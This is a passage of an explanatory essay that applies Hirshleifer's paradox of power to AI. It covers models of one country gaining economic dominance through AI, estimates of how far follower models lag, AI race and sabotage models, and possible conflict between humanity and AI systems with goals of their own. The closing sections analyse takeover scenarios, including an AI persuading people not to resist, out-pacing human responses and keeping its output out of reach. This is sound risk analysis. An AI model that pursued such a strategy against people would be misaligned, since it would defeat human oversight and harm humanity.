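A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of AI. Sytsma's main theoretical result is that a lead can also grow without one, if the gaps feed one another strongly enough. The condition depends on whether hardware limits deployment, which gives four cases in combination with the speed at which ordinary capital, such as factories, responds to higher productivity:

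| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead grows if β × ρ > λx × λz | The lead grows if β × μ > λx × (λh + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same condition, but the income gap opens more slowly | The same inequality is enough for the lead to grow, through a chain of delayed effects |

Within the ranges above, a positive λx satisfies all of these conditions, so the interesting cases are those where λx is negative and technology spreads to the follower.

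When hardware is plentiful, the leader's wider use of AI improves the AI, which leads to still wider use. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The lead grows if the product of the two feedback strengths, βρ, is greater than λxλz, the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would fade without this feedback. If each gap would fade by about a fifth a year (λx = λz = −0.2), λxλz is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, since βρ is 0.09.

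When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, run more AI and learn from that. Growing the lead this way takes heavy investment. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 0.9, μ has to exceed about 0.036. Sytsma matches μ to the share of national income that goes into AI infrastructure, so the threshold is about 3.6% of income a year. The range for μ runs from 0.3%, which reflects spending in 2025, to 10%, a wartime level of mobilisation.

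### Results of 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the parameters at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely. The leader's head start was between 3 and 24 months. The benchmark for extreme dominance was an income 100 times the follower's. Starting from equal incomes, the leader can reach that in 20 years by growing about 26 percentage points a year faster.

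| Head start | Lead fades (fast capital, slow capital) | Gap reaches 100 to 1 (fast capital, slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20%, 24% | 46%, 39% |
| 6 months | 20%, 22% | 53%, 45% |
| 12 months | 21%, 20% | 57%, 46% |
| 24 months | 22%, 20% | 62%, 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead met the condition for growth but stayed below 100 to 1. The leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so counting them as dominance would be misleading.

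In Sytsma's model, a longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changes how often leads fade. This is because the model's parameters determine whether a lead grows or fades, regardless of its size, as long as the same limits on hardware apply. The model therefore has neither the tipping point nor the ceiling that the repeated version of Hirshleifer's model has at m = 4. Sytsma notes that a ceiling would appear if followers caught up faster when they were further behind.

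Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two depended on the development flywheel, which usually runs into a shortage of hardware. According to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

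These proportions depend heavily on the range for λx. Five-eighths of the interval from −0.30 to 0.50 lies above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had an intelligence explosion because of how Sytsma drew the parameters. On that basis, about 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives an intelligence explosion a one-in-five chance should expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of cases instead of 51%.

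The upper limit of 0.50 is doubtful. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that automated research could make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma uses a value of four, then assumes that half of software progress matters and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. On these assumptions, the technology gap would grow by about 0.5 in a year. But λx measures growth per unit of existing gap, so it equals this figure only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A λx of 0.50 implies slower growth than the estimate when the lead is smaller and faster growth when it is larger.

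### What a follower can do

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and its hardware expansion, for example by restricting chips and supply chains. In "ecosystem containment", it limits the spread of the leader's AI to other countries through technical standards and purchasing rules. The responses prevented a hundredfold gap in these shares of runs:

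| Response at a gap of 5 to 1 | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps most when there is an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts while the gap is small, but its success rate drops quickly as the gap widens. The same change in the parameters has less effect when the gap is already large, because less time and distance remain before it reaches 100 to 1.

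The results only partly support Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than intensity. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a gap of 5 to 1 it is three times as successful as weak denial. Denial does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because the modelled policies are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which can't make λx negative in a run where λx starts at 0.3.

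### What the model leaves out

In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits what a bloc can produce. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that dominance is still possible, but feedback through deployment is weaker as long as human workers matter to production. The model also has each bloc making a single good, parameters that never change, and no other countries that could trade with the follower or join it against the leader.

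Sytsma also assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that an intelligence explosion would make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. If they are right, Sytsma's assumption is least likely to hold in the runs with an intelligence explosion, which account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

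### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He describes how a country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms, though he calls the argument speculative.

When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson expects this to change after AGI, because a country could then turn output into more labour, in the form of AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the formula

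Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, the formula gives:

| Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
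| 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

The smaller economy triples, while the larger one grows 200-fold. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so at best it describes a limited period. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the United States' share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

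No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised firms in several countries. Davidson replies that a leader could gradually separate its economy from others, or use the threat of separation to get favourable terms. When output doubles every year or faster, a temporary loss might seem worth accepting for lasting dominance.

Members of a dominant bloc might also worry that part of the bloc will later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop them, since a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government could prevent a split.

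His second argument is that a leader could claim resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This would widen its lead only if being first brought a disproportionate share, because the ratio between countries would not change if each captured resources in proportion to its output. But even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output might lose its lead once others had copied its technology, but not if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's energy.

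Davidson thinks it is unlikely but possible that a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month. He had earlier estimated a doubling about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the same growth would take nearly nine years. He later came to think fast enough growth was more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

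### Whether imitation can keep up

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader has discovered. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. AGI might spread even more readily, because the leader would gain most by combining its AI with factories, materials and workers around the world. For example, American AI companies might compete to help German manufacturers build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany.

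Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The country's own companies would have reason to resist, because they would lose sales. He thinks such an effort is most likely to come from the United States and its allies, as an extension of existing controls on chip exports, or from a small group that had seized power.

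The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If AI made a country's research 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. The disagreement then depended on how far behind the followers' AI would be. If progress were 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lag would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson accepted that copying might be too slow then, but pointed out that software progress could level off years before industry finished its physical expansion. Followers would then have time to obtain nearly equal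 AI and catch up. Kokotajlo expected industry to expand too quickly for that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons to expect a lead to erode. They cite the argument that additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers (distillation), which requires only ordinary paid access. And a state could steal the model itself. They put most AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a company can withstand the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state.

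A lead that followers keep cutting back may never become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination might require AI many steps ahead of a rival's, not just one. They don't consider any of this conclusive, because AI could improve security, and more efficient algorithms could let a leader pull away even if added computing power brings diminishing returns. Followers might also resort to sabotage, but that is a form of conflict rather than economic feedback.

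Copying and theft mainly close the gap in technology. In Sytsma's terms, they make λx more negative but don't give the follower more chips or data centres. Sytsma's summary cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The model showed that a follower could close a capability gap through greater efficiency, but a country with equally good AI and much less hardware still can't run as much of it.

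### How large the leads are now

Researchers usually measure a lead by how many months ago the best models reached the level of a follower's best model today. Many comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which are available only through their developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the research group's estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for hacking and other cyber skills in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the figures. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 tests and distinguishes those with public questions from those with private ones.

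| Comparison | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, overall | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, overall | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 | The Decoder |
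| Open-weight behind closed, visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Followers are thus months behind, not years, but the estimates show no clear trend because they cover different skills and use different tests. Observers also disagree about what comes next. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The same week, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*,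 contrasted three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Technology probably spreads more easily among many developers, and controls that hold back one may not hold back the rest.

Followers' models lag further behind on private tests, which suggests that they do better on questions their developers could have prepared for. The choice of test can also favour the leader. One participant in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a discussion of a US government evaluation, says that a harsh critic could accuse the government of choosing tests that only it can run and on which American models do best.

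The lead looks much smaller when measured by test scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed, and Business Today (2026) gives the American lead as 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported about 3%. A lead of a few per cent can still represent months of work, especially when the best models score close to the maximum.

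If AI progress speeds up, followers can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, while the best closed model by then scored 60. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. Epoch AI calculated that the leading models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would be a lag of about seven months. The lag was only four months, so the leaders had probably been improving faster than before.

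## What the paradox suggests about conflict involving AI

A follower that can't copy the leader's AI fast enough might instead try to hold the leader back through theft, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, which would be conflict in Hirshleifer's sense. His model might also describe a struggle between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. Applying the model to either case requires deciding what its terms stand for.

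Published work offers some guidance on applying Hirshleifer's model to AI. In a draft essay on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose using the ratio and difference formulas for conflicts between AI systems, where each side's force is the compute (computing power) it spends on the conflict. They cite Hirshleifer's 1989 article on success formulas but not his work on the paradox. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's economic power will come to depend on how many AI chips it has and how capable its AI is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) includes decisiveness in its model of an AI race.

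| Term in the model | Meaning in a conflict involving AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (R) | Compute, capital and territory | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein for compute; otherwise inference |
| Productivity (a) | Income from using AI in the economy | Inference from Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Fighting quality (b) | Military, cyber and persuasive ability | Inference |
| Decisiveness (m) | How far a lead in capability settles the outcome | Emery and colleagues, for races |
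| Common pool | Whatever either side could take from the other | Inference |

Applying the paradox to AI is also an inference. The worked figures below are calculated from invented numbers, so they illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

### Sabotage by a follower

If the poorer side's stronger incentive to fight carries over to AI, we should expect a country that falls further behind to put a growing share of its resources into blocking the leader.

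Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar behaviour for a different reason. They argue that a rival with vastly better AI would threaten other states' survival whether it controlled that AI or lost control of it. Superpowers will therefore disable any project that threatens to put them at a large disadvantage. Knowing this, no state would risk an open bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To stop a rival's project, states could use means ranging from spying and covert tampering with an AI's training to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, missile strikes.

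Their argument depends on sabotage being much easier than protection. They estimate that a data centre buried deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it.

In Hirshleifer's terms, the follower would have higher fighting quality, which can outweigh the effect of decisive conflict. At m = 4, the gap between a leader with 160 units and a follower with 20 would normally widen from 8:1 to about 12:1. If each unit spent on sabotage offsets four units spent on protection, the gap narrows to 1.9:1, and the leader has to put 58% of its resources into protection, up from 23%.

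This calculation treats sabotage as a way of capturing income, but wrecking a data centre usually earns the attacker nothing. A follower that cared only about its own income would steal the leader's models instead. Sabotage makes sense for a state that cares about its relative position or fears what the leader will do later. The paradox therefore explains theft better than it explains sabotage, for which Hendrycks and colleagues offer the more plausible motive.

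Katzke and Futerman (2024) come closer to the paradox in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they argue that a state unable to keep pace with a rival's arms programme may try to disrupt it, especially if the programme promises a decisive military advantage. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, were misled about its progress, or thought they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. The leader loses its lead if rivals can steal its research, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

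In the historical precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the side ahead in nuclear technology attacked, or considered attacking, one that was catching up. The precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme, and Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They are less helpful than they look, because a side that is behind in AI would be attacking the leader, which might retaliate with greater force. Katzke and Futerman reply that a follower might expect a limited attack to stay limited, since neither side would want a nuclear war.

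A leader could also try to make an attack less attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and tries to convince its rival that it will not use the advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. If the rival does not believe this, it may start a preventive conflict. In the paradox's terms, a credible promise gives the rival something to lose. But the leader has to make the promise before it has the advantage and keep it afterwards, when nobody can force it to.

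### Decisiveness in models of an AI race

In an AI race, a developer can also get ahead by neglecting safety. Emery and colleagues model two developers with different capabilities. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus that level. The chance of winning depends on the difference between their performances, multiplied by m. The winner's AI then works safely with a probability equal to the safety level the winner chose. Otherwise, a disaster leaves both sides with nothing.

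This m belongs to the difference formula, so it can't be compared with the threshold of 3 in Hirshleifer's model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

Under most parameter values, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting corners improves a developer's odds of winning by more. Emery and his co-authors prove this for developers who don't know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when m is infinite than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, risk rises steeply with m at first, then falls slightly once m exceeds 20.

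Developers who learn that their capabilities are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut more corners. In the main numerical example, this knowledge makes disaster more likely when m is above about 6 and less likely when m is below that.

The limit of infinite m, which reproduces a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors, closely parallels the strong form of the paradox. Suppose that capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.45, and losing to the rival lowers a developer's payoff by 90% of the value of winning. Under the formulas in Emery and colleagues, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower 0.05. The follower gives up just enough extra safety to erase the leader's advantage in performance, much as the poorer side matches the richer side's force. It still loses, because in this limit even the smallest edge makes the leader certain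 to win.

The route to advanced AI would partly determine how decisive a real race is. Emery and his co-authors suggest that m would be high if progress came from running known algorithms on more compute, since the developer with more compute could be confident of staying ahead. It would be low if researchers still had to search for the right algorithms, because the follower might find them first. They offer this as a reasoned guess about the direction and do not estimate m for any actual race.

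*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula to model when two states would stop developing superintelligence. It replaces m with an uncertainty parameter, σ = 1/m. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which gives it a better chance of winning but a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. The harm from losing control, C, falls on both states and is measured relative to the value of winning safely, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

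Their threshold formulas give the following results when the loser of the race gets nothing:

| Leader's advantage | σ | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | Never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| None | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | Never | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | C above 3.6 |
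| 0.2 | 0.2 | C below 0.7 | C from 0.7 to 1.6 | Never | C above 1.6 |

When there is less uncertainty, the race is more decisive, and states must fear a catastrophe more before they will stop. They are more willing to pause if the winner's prize is smaller.

In what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, which resembles the weak form of the paradox. With a lead of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the follower has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone, so racing narrows the gap but leaves it behind. The follower risks little by racing because it probably would not have won anyway, whereas the leader would endanger a likely victory.

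Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, have no option between racing and pausing, and stop competing when either one succeeds. C also depends on what each state believes, so a follower that doubts loss of control would do great harm will race when a more worried one would stop.

Katzke and Futerman instead treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Hirshleifer's model has no such peaceful equilibrium, because a side can always gain by arming against an unarmed rival. Whether AI rivals resemble his contenders therefore depends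 on how much a state endangers itself by racing alone.

A steeper contest doesn't always make the side that is behind try harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology that might end in disaster, and each can see when the other stops. The limit on how far they might go is higher when the contest is steeper, meaning that market shares are more sensitive to a technological lead. In one example, the limit is 1.0 when shares are always equal, 3.5 at a sensitivity of 1, and 4.7 at a sensitivity of 2. In the equilibrium the paper plots, both firms go to the limit at low sensitivity, but above about 1.8, one firm stops early and lets the other go on.

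Together, these models suggest that the danger changes with the size of the lead. When the sides are nearly even, their main temptation is to neglect safety. When one side is far ahead, its rival has less hope of winning the race and more reason to stop the leader by other means.

### Humanity starts as the richer side

It isn't obvious whether humanity or AI would be the weaker side in a conflict. AI systems own no property, and humans control nearly all the world's land, factories and chips. An AI with goals of its own would therefore start out poorer than humanity, even if it had the overwhelming abilities people usually imagine, so the paradox would at first work in its favour.

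Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses roughly this stage. It considers AI systems that have human-level power, goals that conflict with humanity's and the ability to reason strategically. It uses the bargaining model of war, in which both sides can gain by settling because fighting would destroy part of what they want.

Goldstein takes the chance of victory as given, while the paradox concerns how the two sides' efforts determine it. The two approaches complement each other, because the better a side could do in a fight, the more it can demand in a settlement.

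Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, to make peace more attractive. Hirshleifer's model supports this, but it also implies that secure property makes a very poor side worse off, so an AI that owns almost nothing would lose by it unless trade made up the difference.

Even a good bargain may not last. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, so an AI could demand better terms later, and humans would foresee this. The side losing power would have a reason to attack while it still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The paradox doesn't include this motive because it covers only a single round.

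### Whether humans would mobilise

If AI became the stronger side, the paradox would protect humanity only if people put a large share of their resources into resisting. They do so automatically in the model, but real people would first have to notice that they were in a conflict.

Goldstein gives reasons to doubt that they would. Many people may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so see no opponent to bargain with or arm against. Test scores are also a poor guide to danger, since nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war.

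An AI could also use persuasion to stop people from mobilising, a possibility Hirshleifer's model leaves out. The success formula treats persuasion as another kind of force, and each contender chooses its own fighting effort and cannot persuade the other to fight less. This concern about persuasion is an inference from the model, not Goldstein's point.

People would also have to agree that the conflict was real and share the burden of fighting it. Some would be profiting from the AI systems, and each country might hope that others would act. This is the collective action problem in Hausken's model, and AI systems might have it too. Goldstein cites Thomas Schelling's observation that twenty people can fail to overpower one man with six bullets if they can't coordinate, and suggests that AI systems with very different designs might also have trouble acting together. Copies of a single system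 would probably find it easier.

Resources are useful in a fight only if they can be turned into force. Biological and chemical weapons do nothing to software. Data centres may stand inside cities, where an attack on them would kill many people. AI systems may also make decisions much faster than people can respond. But AI needs electricity and chips, and as long as people run the power stations and chip factories, they can resist without conventional weapons by withholding both.

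### A general advantage or a military one

The outcome also depends on what the AI is better at. Suppose that humanity and an AI each have 100 units of resources and the AI is a hundred times better at production, at fighting or at both. Humanity could produce 100 units of income by itself. The equations for skill give it the following shares of joint income, with its income after the semicolon:

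| The AI's hundredfold advantage | Humanity's result at m = 1 | Humanity's result at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | 71%; 4,142 | 76%; 1,880 |
| Both | 10%; 905 | 0.8%; 82 |
| Fighting only | 9%; 9 | 0.8%; 0.8 |
| Both, but humanity commits only a tenth of its resources to fighting | 3%; 308 | 0.1%; 13 |

An AI that is good only at production makes humanity rich, because people can take much of what it makes, while an AI that is good only at fighting leaves people almost nothing. If the AI is good at both, humanity's share is nearly the same as when it is good only at fighting, but the total is so much larger that people are better off than they would be on their own at m = 1 and only somewhat worse off at m = 4.

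The last row shows how much humanity's income depends on mobilisation. At m = 4, holding back nine-tenths of its resources from fighting reduces that income by more than four-fifths. What humanity produces with those resources adds little, because its entire output is tiny compared with the AI's.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. General intelligence should help with both production and conflict. But AI might become good at hacking and persuasion, which need only software, well before it can run mines and factories, which also need machinery. Its early advantage would then be greater in conflict than in production.

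### Whether AI would still need human production

The table assumes that the AI does not depend on anything humans produce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens if it does. In its model, the AI reaches its full output only if humans receive enough resources to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise, it produces a fraction θ of that output, which ranges from 0 for an AI that depends completely on humans to 1 for one that doesn't need them.

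Humans might stay as well off as they were before AI even if the AI does not care about them. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only 10% of all resources to match their earlier standard of living. If that 10% also sustains their labour and institutions, a deal that benefits both sides exists as long as θ, the share of its full output the AI could produce alone, is below 0.9. Above 0.9, the AI would lose by giving people that 10%.

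After that, people's only leverage would be the damage they could do. A fully independent AI will agree to leave them the 10% they need only if it would lose more than 10% of its potential output in a conflict. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that this leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because a given amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output.

In Hirshleifer's equations, a larger general advantage also reduces the AI's losses from conflict. In the table's case of a hundredfold advantage at m = 1, the AI loses 18% of what it could have produced in peace. With a thousandfold advantage, it loses 6%. At m = 4, the losses are 4% and 0.7%, respectively.

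Mohseni concludes that mutual dependence can't replace alignment, in which the AI shares human goals closely enough to leave people well off for their own sake. This conclusion assumes that the AI's dependence on humans will end, but it need not end if new tasks for humans keep appearing, as some economists expect.

### The case that the paradox protects humanity

A very capable AI may gain more from production than from fighting people for the last few per cent. Every unit it moves into fighting greatly reduces its output, while people produce so little by comparison that they can devote themselves to resisting. With a thousandfold advantage in both production and fighting, the AI would stop short of taking everything even at m = 4. Humanity would receive only 0.1% of joint income, but that would be 131 units, more than the 100 it could produce alone. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's related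 argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

Humans might also have allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that one in ten advanced AI systems shares human values. If a single system takes over, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome. If many systems coexist, about a tenth will side with humanity, and people might gain influence by joining a larger coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could still be casualties of a long conflict among AI systems.

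But this protection depends on the AI caring only about its income in the current round. With a hundredfold general advantage at m = 1, the AI earns the most by putting 9 of its 100 units into fighting. If it put in 20, it would lose 7% of its income but reduce humanity's by 58%. It might accept that loss to end the conflict for good, since it would never have to arm against people again. It might also want unlimited resources, and Mohseni finds that an AI with such goals would have to be almost perfectly aligned to leave people as well off as before. A share of 0.1% would also do people little good if it didn't include enough farmland or breathable air, which a single measure of income does not show.

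### The case that the paradox does not apply

The paradox requires that the weaker side has time to mobilise and can affect the outcome by doing so. In a conflict with advanced AI, the weaker side might have neither the time nor the ability. Goldstein excludes vastly superior systems for a similar reason. People who step on ant-hills don't weigh the costs of a war with the ants, because the ants can't impose any.

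In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of conflict between two AI systems, timing can decide the outcome instead of effort. The leader disables its rival if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. With a lag of about 60 days, an attack time of about 6 days and a defence time of about 3, the leader is almost certain to win. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30, its chance is about 0.3%. The resources each side is willing to commit affect the outcome only through these times, so a follower willing to put everything into defence still loses if the attack comes first.

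There may also be no common pool. An AI could keep its output where people can't reach it, while their land and energy supplies stay exposed. People would then be fighting only to keep what they have. They could not win a share of the AI's much larger output, which is where the high incomes in the table come from.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves doubt that the timing model fits a conflict with humanity. A lag has no natural meaning for people, who are not developing towards superintelligence, and disempowering all of humanity would probably resemble a conventional war more than a cyberattack, so they recommend the economics of conflict for this case. The ant-hill comparison applies only once the difference in power has become extreme. Before then, people could build defences, keep control of chips and electricity, or, as Goldstein proposes, limit how quickly AI capabilities grow.

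Openly preparing for war with an advanced AI could bring about the conflict it was meant to deter, because an AI that expects an attack has more reason to fight. In a simple game in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans choose whether to trust the AI or strike first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace is possible if the AI expects to do worse by confronting people than by leaving them alone. Otherwise, conflict is the only equilibrium. Defences that make people harder to defeat without threatening the AI would carry less risk of provoking it.
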